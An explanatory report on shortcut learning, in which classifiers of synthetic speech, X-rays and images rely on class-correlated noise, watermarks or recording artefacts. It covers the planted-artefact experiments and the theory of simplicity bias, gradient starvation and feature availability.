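# Shortcut learning when noise or recording artefacts separate the classes of a benchmark

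## What is a shortcut, and why does a good test score not reveal it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system does well on a test for a reason its designers did not intend. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, may appear to recognise synthetic speech or pneumonia while responding to something incidental that accompanies one class in the data, such as a faint hiss, a compression trace or a metal marker at the edge of an X-ray. In this report, "the phenomenon" means what the benchmark is meant to test. An artefact is a trace of recording, processing or deliberate perturbation that is not part of the phenomenon. It is class-correlated if it appears more often in one class than in the other.

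A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled examples and a way of scoring models on them. In the two-class case, every example is either positive (the voice is synthetic, the patient has the disease) or negative. Developers usually shuffle the examples and use perhaps 80% for training and the rest for testing. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training examples. The developers then freeze the model, run it on the test examples and count how often it is right. Because the model was not trained on the test examples, a high score rules out that it merely memorised the training set.

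The shuffling makes the test statistically fair, but it also hides the artefact. Suppose a collection has 10,000 recordings, half of them positive, and an artefact occurs in 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. A random fifth of the collection contains about 1,000 positives, of which 950 carry the artefact, give or take a dozen, and about 1,000 negatives, of which roughly 50 carry it. Because the artefact is distributed in the test data much as it was in training, a model that has learned to detect only the artefact performs about equally well on both. Collecting ten times as many recordings in the same way would not change these proportions.

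### Rules that work until the data change

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the definition of a shortcut on which later work builds. It treats a trained model as a decision rule and sorts such rules by the data they work on. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on the training data and on test data drawn from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.), but fails on data drawn from a different distribution ("out of distribution", or o.o.d.). The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

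In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved to other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training pictures don't indicate which rule the designers wanted. A test set made by a random split has the same layout, so all three rules give the same answers on it and the score can't show which one the network learned.

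The definition identifies a shortcut by a failure, but a model can fail on unfamiliar data without having taken a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases for detectors of synthetic speech. If a telephone line degrades every test recording, human and synthetic alike, almost any detector gets worse. This is domain shift, and it does not mean that the model learned the wrong features. A shortcut also requires a property that correlates with the label in the training data only because of how someone assembled the data, and a model whose internal representation encodes that property. The model then fails when the link between property and label changes, even if the acoustic conditions stay the same.

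*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from a group at TU Darmstadt, therefore defines shortcuts in terms of features. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Under this definition, a model can depend on a shortcut for years without a visible error if every test set has the same artefact in the same class. Both definitions depend on what people intend the model to learn. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, and that nobody can write the rule down for hard problems, which is why people use machine learning for them.

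### Clever Hans

An older name for shortcut learning is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also needed the questioner to know the answer. Without realising it, questioners tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed with a small jerk of the head when Hans reached it, and he took this as his cue to stop.

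The commission was right that nobody cheated, but more performances of the usual kind could not have shown what the horse was responding to. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs*, a study of dogs and pointing gestures, reports that the case led animal researchers to build apparatus that minimises contact between experimenter and animal. Machine-learning researchers now speak of a "Clever Hans effect" when a model's correct answers depend on an unintended cue. Geirhos and colleagues draw on the same tradition when they advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score.

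### Where class-correlated artefacts come from

Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time in front of water than landbirds do, so a classifier that identifies birds by the background has learned a real but unwanted regularity. *Navigating Shortcuts* contrasts this with correlations that exist only because of how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others. Artefacts from noise, recording and processing are mostly of this second kind.

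Researchers sometimes add noise or artefacts to one class on purpose. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) added white noise to only one class of an existing speech benchmark to provoke a shortcut under controlled conditions.

Recording conditions usually become shortcuts by accident. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was at each hospital.

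Processing after the recording can mark a class just as clearly. Rubio and colleagues name peak normalisation as one case, which scales a waveform so that its loudest point reaches a set level. If a speech synthesiser normalises its output but nobody normalises the human recordings, the peak level reveals the class. Unequal stretches of silence, a well-known problem in speech data, can arise in a similar way. Sometimes the file format is enough, because photographs saved as JPEG files and generated images saved as PNG files differ in their compression traces, whatever they depict.

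These operations create a shortcut only when they affect one class more than the other. Noise that falls equally on both classes may make the task harder, but it carries no information about the label. An imbalance is easy to overlook because the two classes of a benchmark often come from different sources. For example, human speech may come from a studio and synthetic speech from software, or sick patients may come from a clinic and healthy people from somewhere else.

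### Leakage and confounding

Shortcuts are easily confused with data leakage, partly because "leakage" has a narrow and a wide meaning. *Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition* uses the narrow one, in which information from the test set influences training. This can happen when the same patient or a duplicate file appears in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the wide one, which covers any spurious relationship between inputs and label that arises from how people collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. This definition includes class-correlated artefacts. The paper's survey found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and its eight types of leakage include sampling bias, with the example of pneumonia models that do not carry over from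 one hospital to another.

The narrow meaning of leakage is more useful here because the remedies differ. Developers can fix narrow leakage by separating the training and test data properly, but that does not remove an artefact. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) illustrate this in *All I Hear is Noise*. They examined five collections of clinical speech and placed each speaker entirely in the training part or entirely in the test part. One collection, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict, and they trained a classifier to predict the recording site instead. Given only the stretches in which a speech detector found no speech, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, and 1 is perfect.) If the healthy speakers had come from one site and the patients from another, the same cue would have predicted the diagnosis.

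In causal analysis, a "confounder" is a common cause of two other variables, which makes them correlate although neither affects the other. In the X-ray case, the confounder is the hospital, because it determines both which token appears on the scan and which mix of patients gets scanned. The token is the artefact, and the model's rule for predicting the diagnosis from the token is the shortcut. Many machine-learning papers, including work by Sahidullah and colleagues, use these terms interchangeably, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning. The distinction is useful in practice because a shortcut can exist without a confounder. When an experimenter adds noise to every positive example, the label itself determines where the noise goes, so there is no third variable to look for.

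### Three tests of one rule

In the 10,000 recordings, the artefact appears in 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. A crude model could call a recording positive if the artefact is present and negative if it is absent. Its test score depends entirely on which test recordings contain the artefact.

In a matched test, the artefact goes with the same class as in training, so 95% of positives and 5% of negatives carry it. A rule that labels an example positive only when it carries the artefact is then 95% accurate. In a clean test, no example carries the artefact, so the rule labels everything negative and, with balanced classes, is 50% accurate. A reversed test moves the artefact to the other class, so 5% of positives and 95% of negatives carry it, and the rule is 5% accurate.

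A model that detects the phenomenon with 90% accuracy and ignores the artefact scores 90% on all three tests, assuming that adding or removing the artefact does not obscure the phenomenon. On the matched test, which is the one a random split produces, it scores five points below the artefact detector, so anyone choosing between the two by benchmark score would wrongly pick the artefact detector.

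A reversed test can also give clearer evidence of a shortcut than a clean test. A score of 50% on a clean test is ambiguous, because the model may have relied on the artefact, or the cleaning may have damaged the recordings so much that the model could no longer classify them. A score of 5% on a balanced reversed test is much less ambiguous. To be wrong that consistently, a model has to detect something that correlates with the label and associate it with the wrong class.

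Accuracy also depends on the proportions of the classes. If only one recording in ten in the clean test were positive, the rule that calls everything negative would be 90% accurate despite missing every positive one. Two other measures avoid this problem. Both use the numerical score that most classifiers output, which becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. A positive example below the threshold is a miss, and a negative example above it is a false alarm. Raising the threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

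The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. An EER of 0% is perfect and 50% is chance. A value near 100% means the model separates the classes well but with the labels swapped. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of positives detected against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the classes are perfectly separated but with the labels swapped.

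The artefact rule scores an example 1 if it carries the artefact and 0 if it does not, so its AUC can be calculated by hand. On the matched test, the probability that a random positive carries the artefact and a random negative does not is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The two tie with probability 0.095, and ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95.

| Test | Positives with artefact | Negatives with artefact | Accuracy | EER | AUC |
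| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.05 |

Trained models do produce error rates like the one in the bottom row. Sahidullah and colleagues perturbed one class in training and the other in testing, and obtained EERs far above 50% from speech detectors, a result they call label flipping.

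## What happens when noise is added to one class on purpose?

Sahidullah and colleagues measured the error rates they call label flipping in experiments where they added the artefacts themselves. Researchers who add an artefact know which recordings have it, and can move it to the other class to see whether the model's decisions change accordingly. When an artefact is accidental, nobody knows exactly which recordings carry it or what else differs between the classes.

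The experiments used ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark for detecting synthetic speech. Its training data contain six kinds of synthesised or voice-converted speech alongside human speech, and its test data contain thirteen.

### The design

An intervention replaces a recording x with an altered version f(x; z). The function f is the type of alteration, such as adding noise, and z is its strength, which usually varies at random between recordings. The probability of applying f is set separately for each class in the training data and each class in the test data. In the main experiments this probability is 0 or 1, so the alteration affects either every recording in a subset or none.

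*How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), a smaller version of the study by the same four researchers, gives the exact strengths. For white noise, the signal-to-noise ratio varied between 0 and 30 decibels. At 0 decibels the noise is as powerful as the speech, and at 30 it has a thousandth of the power. No single noise level marks the class, so a model has to recognise the noise over a wide range of levels to exploit it.

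Sahidullah and colleagues kept the labels, the number of recordings, the model architectures and the training recipe the same. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference in error has to come from the altered recordings. They tested two very different detectors. The first was a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a classical statistical method that describes the frequency content of each class with a set of overlapping bell curves and checks which class fits a new recording better. The second was AASIST, a neural network that works directly on the waveform. They trained AASIST with RawBoost, which randomly distorts training recordings to make a detector more robust.

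### White noise

The table gives the equal error rates, in per cent, for white noise. Shim and colleagues report an error rate of 7.92% for the GMM on unaltered data.

| Noise in training | Noise in test | GMM | AASIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human speech only | Human speech only | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic speech only | Synthetic speech only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Human speech only | Synthetic speech only | 99.98 | 99.82 |
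| Synthetic speech only | Human speech only | 99.99 | 99.95 |
| Both classes | Both classes | 23.59 | 4.05 |
| Both classes | Neither class | 43.51 | 3.50 |
| Neither class | Both classes | 52.55 | 14.71 |
| Neither class | Synthetic speech only | 21.06 | 1.06 |
| Neither class | Human speech only | 32.28 | 13.27 |

The first two rows show matched tests. Noise normally makes speech harder to classify, and when both classes are noisy, the GMM's error rate triples to 23.59%. But when only one class is noisy, the same GMM makes almost no errors. On its own, this result would wrongly suggest that a method from the 1990s had solved synthetic speech detection.

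In the reversed tests, both detectors have error rates above 99.8%. They had learned to treat noise as a sign of human speech, or of synthetic speech, and continued to do so when the noise moved to the other class. AASIST is much more accurate than the other detector on ordinary noisy speech, but it still failed these tests, and RawBoost's random distortions did not prevent the failure.

The remaining rows are controls for the possibility that the detectors merely failed on unfamiliar noise. Unfamiliar noise alone does greatly harm the GMM. After training on unaltered speech, with no planted shortcut, its error rate is 52.55%, about chance, on a test with noise in both classes.

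The reversed results come from the training data rather than from unfamiliar noise, because the last two rows contain the same kind of test data. When only the synthetic test recordings are noisy, AASIST has an error rate of 1.06% after training on unaltered data and 99.82% after training with noise in the human speech.

### Artefacts that the detectors used less

Sahidullah and colleagues ran the same experiment with four other alterations. Each cell below gives the range of results when the artefact was in either the human or the synthetic speech during training.

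| Alteration | GMM, matched | GMM, reversed | AASIST, matched | AASIST, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White noise | 0.00–0.01 | 99.98–99.99 | 0.01–0.22 | 99.82–99.95 |
| MP3 compression | 0.00 | 97.85–99.99 | 0.52–0.88 | 35.96–36.03 |
| Mu-law coding | 0.38–0.41 | 78.79–82.02 | 1.62–1.98 | 1.64–2.26 |
| Blanked non-speech | 0.57–2.40 | 81.67–90.53 | 0.56–1.33 | 1.90–27.06 |
| Loudness normalisation | 7.61–7.83 | 8.44–9.00 | 1.32–2.20 | 7.79–9.88 |

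Loudness normalisation hardly affected the GMM, whose error rate stayed within about a point of its unaltered 7.92%. AASIST relied on it somewhat, since its error rate rose from about 2% or less to between 8% and 10%. A plausible reason for the small effect is that the researchers set each recording to a random target within an 18-decibel range, which leaves little to distinguish a normalised recording from one that was already that loud. Setting every recording in one class to the same level might well have given a different result.

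Mu-law coding, a method from telephony, rounds a waveform to a limited number of levels, which leaves small rounding errors. The GMM relied on them, and its error rate rose to about 80% in the reversed test. AASIST was largely unaffected, with an error rate of about 2% whichever class was coded, close to the 1.88% when both were.

RawBoost may explain part of this. Shim and colleagues, who mention no such augmentation, report 42% to 49% for a neural network in the reversed mu-law test and 94% or more with MP3. They print identical figures for their two networks in every row, presumably through a copying error, so it is unclear which network the figures above belong to. The GMM figures for the planted shortcuts are the same in both papers, so the 2026 paper reuses them rather than replicating them.

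Both papers also conclude that altering the synthetic speech in training has more effect than altering the human speech. The table clearly supports this only for blanked non-speech with AASIST, where the reversed error rates are 27.06% and 1.90%. With noise and MP3 compression, AASIST's figures are almost equal.

### When only some test recordings carry the artefact

Real artefacts rarely occur in all of one class and none of the other, so Sahidullah and colleagues also varied the share of altered recordings in each class of the test data. To save computation, they still altered either all or none of the recordings in each class of the training data.

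Suppose a detector has learned to rely only on the artefact, treating it as a sign of human speech. If a share p of the human test recordings and a share q of the synthetic ones carry the artefact, the detector's AUC is ½ + (p − q)/2. The AUC is again 0.95 with the earlier shares of 95% and 5%, but only 0.60 with 60% and 40%. It depends only on the difference between the shares, so the detector is at chance whenever p and q are equal, whether the artefact is in every recording, in none or in half of each class.

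Such a detector's scores would change along the diagonal of a grid with one share on each axis, from the matched corner to the reversed one. Sahidullah and colleagues found roughly this pattern for most alterations after biased training. AASIST was more robust than the GMM, though noise also affected it strongly. After training on unaltered speech, the error rates changed less. They rose gradually as more of the human recordings received noise, MP3 compression or blanking, mostly for the GMM.

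Adding noise to an equal share of each class in the test set is also a useful test of whether a model relies on the noise. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added faint random noise to every pixel of chest X-rays and skin photographs. The noise was correlated with the diagnosis in the training images but balanced across the classes in the test images. A model that relies on the noise can no longer use it to predict the diagnosis, even though the test images are of the kind it trained on.

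### A watermark in place of noise

The main table of the speech study doesn't include a test on clean data after training on biased data. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) includes one, using an inaudible watermark as the artefact. Some speech generators add such a watermark to everything they produce so that others can recognise it as synthetic. Müller and Debus added one of these watermarks, PerTh, to all the synthetic training recordings of ASVspoof 2019 but not to the human ones. They trained one AASIST model on this data and another on unmarked data as a control. They also trimmed the silence at both ends of each recording, because its length is another cue to the class. Removing this easy cue makes the error rates higher than those usually reported.

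In the matched test, the detector trained with the watermark had an error rate of 0.7%, compared with 10.7% for the control. Its error rate was 31.2% in the clean test (control 13.8%), 74.6% in the reversed test (control 16.4%) and 17.4% when both classes carried the watermark (control 12.9%). All figures are averages over three training runs.

A detector that relied only on the watermark would be at 50% in the clean test and near 100% in the reversed one. This detector had evidently learned something about synthetic speech as well, but less than it would have without the watermark. It also did about nine points worse than the control on two other collections of unmarked speech, ASVspoof 2021 and In-the-Wild.

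The control's error rate ranged from 10.7% to 16.4% depending on where the watermark was, so the watermark slightly affects even a detector that never trained on it. This effect is far too small to explain the gap in the reversed test. Two other network architectures gave similar results, with error rates of 0.5% or less in the matched test, about 20% to 22% in the clean test and 67% to 80% in the reversed test.

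### Dust, tints and sensor patterns

Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) ran a related experiment on images in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, imitating four mistakes that can happen when people photograph different classes under different conditions. "Dust" covers a few pixels, "hue" slightly shifts the colour of the whole image, "lens" distorts the border, and "sensor" adds a faint colour pattern like that of a faulty camera chip. Each artefact encoded the class of the training image.

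The researchers then fine-tuned DenseNet-121, an image-recognition network already trained on other data, and tested it on clean images. They used chest X-rays with three labels, everyday objects from ImageNette (a ten-class subset of the ImageNet collection), and the small pictures of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which have 10 and 100 classes. The table shows the accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

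| Dataset | No artefact | Hue | Lens | Dust | Sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID X-rays | 93.7 | 34.1 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 33.7 |
| ImageNette | 87.2 | 47.5 | 84.2 | 88.1 | 40.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 90.0 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 78.5 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR100 | 68.4 | 35.4 | 30.1 | 54.5 | 38.4 |

On the X-rays, every artefact reduced the network's accuracy to roughly a third, the same as guessing among three labels. On ImageNette, dust did not reduce accuracy and the lens effect lowered it by three points, but the hue shift and the sensor pattern roughly halved it. Even then, accuracy stayed far above the 10% expected from random guessing, so the network had still learned something about the objects.

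Müller and colleagues suggest that artefacts have the most effect when the task is hard, as with the X-rays. The table doesn't clearly support this, because of the four, the X-rays have the highest accuracy without an artefact. The network's earlier training may matter more. DenseNet-121 usually comes pre-trained on ImageNet, and if this one was, it had already learned to recognise the ImageNette objects before it was trained on images with dust.

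The reported accuracies come from tests on clean images, and a network trained only on tinted images might do worse on untinted ones even if it hadn't learned a shortcut. A control trained with randomly assigned tints would have separated the two explanations, as would a test with the tints swapped between classes. A shortcut is still the likelier explanation, because four quite different artefacts gave near-chance results on the X-rays.

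The patterns were meant for companies that publish labelled pictures, which could add them to make the pictures useless to anyone who scrapes them for training data. On 8,000 photographs of used cars from an online dealer, the sensor pattern, which people could hardly see, reduced a network's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.8% to 15.2%. The paper also used attribution maps to look for the artefacts.

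### From planted artefacts to real benchmarks

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce an artefact detector with a near-perfect benchmark score, even when the architecture can learn the phenomenon, but not that any particular high score came about that way. ASVspoof 2019 does not have white noise in all of one class and none of the other, and the experiments give little evidence of what a model learns when an artefact appears in 60% of one class's training data and 40% of the other's. Sahidullah and colleagues also point out that they altered one thing at a time, whereas real recordings differ in microphone, room, noise and coding at once.

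Rubio and colleagues object that neither of the two speech studies gives a formal criterion for deciding whether a drop in performance comes from a shortcut or from ordinary mismatch. Their own results show why one is needed. When they removed all frequencies below 2 kilohertz from both classes of the ASVspoof 2019 test data, every detector they tried got much worse, which they attribute to the loss of genuine traces of synthesis that lie partly in that range. The objection is weaker for planted artefacts, because the controls with unaltered training data distinguish shortcuts from mismatch. For an artefact that was in the benchmark from the start, there is no unbiased training set to compare with.

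As a control, Sahidullah and colleagues trained the GMM on unaltered speech and then replaced the pauses with digital zeros in one class of the test data. The error rate, usually 7.92%, fell to 1.82% when the pauses were blanked in the synthetic recordings and rose to 87.18% when they were blanked in the human recordings. The GMM seems to have learned from the original data that blank pauses are a sign of synthetic speech. Blanking the pauses in the synthetic training recordings as well raised the second error rate only slightly, to 90.53%. AASIST, when trained on unaltered speech, stayed below 2% in both tests, so it apparently did not learn this shortcut from the same benchmark. The 2026 paper follows this up by relating detection scores to the noise and pauses measured in the unaltered files.

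There is also direct evidence that a commercial detector of synthetic speech has learned a shortcut like the planted ones. Müller and Debus sent it human recordings, 100 for each watermark they tried. It wrongly flagged 4% of them as synthetic without a watermark and 13% with the PerTh watermark. Nine extra errors in a hundred would be weak evidence alone, but the vendor confirmed that its training data contained a good deal of synthetic speech with PerTh. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, the company that makes PerTh. The detector flagged none of the human recordings marked with WavMark, a watermark it had probably not encountered in training. It still caught nearly all synthetic recordings, with or without a watermark, so a test of how many fakes it catches would not have revealed the fault.

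## Why does a model learn the artefact rather than the phenomenon?

The speech detectors that relied on white noise could have learned to recognise synthetic speech, since the same architectures did so when neither class was noisy. They may have relied on the noise because it predicted the label better, in which case even a statistically perfect learner would have done the same. Or the noise may have been easier to learn, in which case a network may rely on it even if it predicts the label less well. A better training algorithm might help in the second case but not in the first, where relying on the noise is the best way to predict the labels in the training data.

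### When the artefact is the better predictor

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each recording, x for the phenomenon and a for the artefact. The two classes are equally common, and both numbers average +1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones. Within each class, x and a are independent and normally distributed. They differ only in standard deviation, which is 1 for x and 0.25 for a.

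With a threshold at zero, x alone gives an accuracy of 84.1%, because zero lies one standard deviation from each class mean. The same threshold on a gives 99.997%, because zero is four standard deviations from each mean.

The best way to combine the phenomenon x and the artefact a is to compare how probable their observed values are in each class. For a value v from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithm of the density is −(v − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant. Subtracting the result for m = −1 from the result for m = +1 gives ((v + 1)² − (v − 1)²)/(2s²), which simplifies to 2v/s². This is 2x for the phenomenon, where s = 1, and 32a for the artefact, where s = 0.25. The two are independent within each class, so the total is 2x + 32a. Halving it gives the score x + 16a, with a threshold of zero. No rule, linear or not, makes fewer errors on such data.

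In the matched test, positive examples have an average score of 1 + 16 = 17. The variance is 1 + 16² × 0.25² = 17, so the standard deviation is √17, or about 4.12. The threshold is therefore 4.12 standard deviations below the mean, and the accuracy is about 99.998%.

If every test example is now given an artefact value from the negative class, the average score of the positives falls to 1 − 16 = −15, which is 3.64 standard deviations below the threshold. The rule classifies almost everything as negative and is 50% accurate. The AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The difference between their scores has a mean of −15 − (−17) = 2 and a variance of 17 + 17 = 34, so the AUC is about 0.63. Using the phenomenon alone, the mean difference would also be 2 but the variance only 2, and the AUC would be 0.92.

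The AUC falls because the artefact still varies at random within each class. Multiplied by 16, this variation has a standard deviation of 4, much larger than the phenomenon's 1. If every test example had the same artefact value, the accuracy would still be 50%, but the AUC would return to 0.92, because the model would rank the examples as well as the phenomenon allows and only its threshold would be wrong.

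In the reversed test, the positives average 1 − 16 = −15 and the negatives average −1 + 16 = 15. Both averages are 3.64 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the accuracy is about 0.01%.

Training worked as intended in this example. The calculation also gives a baseline for the second cause. If the artefact were as noisy as the phenomenon, the best weights would be equal, the two features would cancel out in the reversed test, and accuracy would be 50%. A model that scored far below 50% in that case would be relying on the artefact more than its predictive value justifies.

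### Simplicity bias

Networks sometimes rely on a feature that predicts the label less well than other features do. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, traced this to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature.

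In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks of different widths and depths on data in which one coordinate was simpler to use than the rest. The simple coordinate needed only one threshold, but it could predict at most 95% of the labels because a tenth of the examples lay in an ambiguous zone around that threshold. Along every other coordinate, positive and negative examples alternated in seven bands, so each of these coordinates needed six thresholds but predicted the label perfectly. All six networks were about 94% to 95% accurate on test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple coordinate between examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the other coordinates.

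The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple coordinate. With that coordinate present, their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%. The coordinate alone allows only 95%, so the networks apparently memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the bands.

In a second experiment, each image in one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and randomly replacing the photographs did not change their output. This experiment separates the two causes less well than the first, because the digits were also slightly better predictors. One of the networks reached only 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks without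 the digits.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier evidence for simplicity bias comes from partly artificial datasets, because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Explaining shortcuts in real benchmarks also requires assuming that the artefact is simpler than the phenomenon, which Shah and colleagues propose as a hypothesis.

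### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias doesn't explain why a network that has found one useful feature doesn't go on to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into a theory of why networks never learn some features.

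Most classifiers are trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a single two-class example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the model's output, signed so that a positive value is correct. The gradient, which determines how the parameters change, is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training, m is near 0 and this factor is about 0.5. Once the model has learned the artefact and m has risen to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The example may still contain plenty of information about the phenomenon, but it now barely changes the parameters.

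Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation as a reduction in the trained model's response to one feature when another is made stronger. They prove that it occurs for two coupled features of unequal strength in an idealised, very wide network. They also recount a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can learn to follow the arrows, and training then no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the games are all in the book.

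One experiment tested the theory on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Each digit was red or green, and its colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test set. With grey digits, the accuracies were 73.5% and 73.0%.

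The low test score alone is not evidence of starvation. Even at 80%, colour was a better predictor than shape, so the best rule for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed. That rule would score 10% on the test.

A second training method, which penalises large outputs, gives better evidence. The penalty stops the model from becoming confident enough from colour alone to shut off the gradient. The network trained this way was 70.0% accurate in training and 68.4% in the test. It had still learned the colour, because both it and the ordinary network scored 9.4% when the researchers erased the digits and left only the colour. With digit and colour together, the new network scored 67.2% and the ordinary one 23.9%. The training data therefore contained enough information about shape, but ordinary training made little use of it. Pezeshki and colleagues chose their settings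 with access to the test data, so the 68.4% should not count as a fair estimate of how well the method works.

The first explanation fits their experiment with celebrity photographs less well, because the task was to recognise hair colour, which is visible in the images. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. An ordinary network was 94.6% accurate overall but only 40.4% accurate on blond men, its worst group. A variant of the penalty, with settings tuned separately for each class, raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%.

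### Predictivity and availability

The "strength" of a feature in this theory combines how well it predicts the label with how easily a network can pick it up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, defining predictivity as the probability that the sign of a feature matches the class, and availability as how easily the model can extract the feature from the input.

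They generated pairs of normally distributed features, a core feature with 90% predictivity and a shortcut with the same or lower predictivity, and mixed them into an input of 100 numbers. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a constant, up to 64 times that of the core feature in the settings they highlight. This scaling does not change the information the shortcut carries. In the calculation above, if a were 64 times larger, its best weight would drop from 16 to 0.25 and every accuracy would stay the same.

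Hermann and colleagues compared each trained network with the statistically optimal rule. Their measure of shortcut bias is 0 if a model relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal rule does, and it can reach 1. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. One network illustrated in the paper had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce shortcut bias.

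A mathematical analysis in the same paper agrees with this. In the analysis, each feature has a scale α and class means of ±μ. A linear network shows no preference between features, but a network of ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. A large scale can therefore outweigh a small difference between the class means. The proof applies to very wide two-layer networks and uses several approximations. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result predicts the direction of the bias much better than its size.

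In images, a feature's size can have the same effect as its scale. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour indicated the class less reliably. They also trained the network to classify birds, with the bird itself indicating the class in 99% of images. Making the background more predictive affected the network much more than it would an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, deleting patches of it and removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

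The two properties may not always be separable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability from a network's learning behaviour and finds that availability rises when the shortcut correlates more closely with the label. On this measure, an artefact in 95% of one class's examples would be more available than the same artefact in 60% of them. The paper also finds that the measure can miss a shortcut if the network learns another one sooner.

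### Noise that makes images unlearnable

Others had designed patterns to make published pictures useless for training before Müller and colleagues did. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) changed each pixel of a training image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a change people can't normally see. They either gave each image its own noise or used one noise pattern for a whole class.

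Random noise did little harm when it differed from image to image, but when it was the same throughout a class, it ruined the network's accuracy on clean images. Most of that damage came after the fifteenth pass through the data, and stopping the training at that point avoided much of it. The network seems to have learned something about the objects and then lost it, which does not fit the simple account in which it learns the artefact first and then has no gradient left for anything else.

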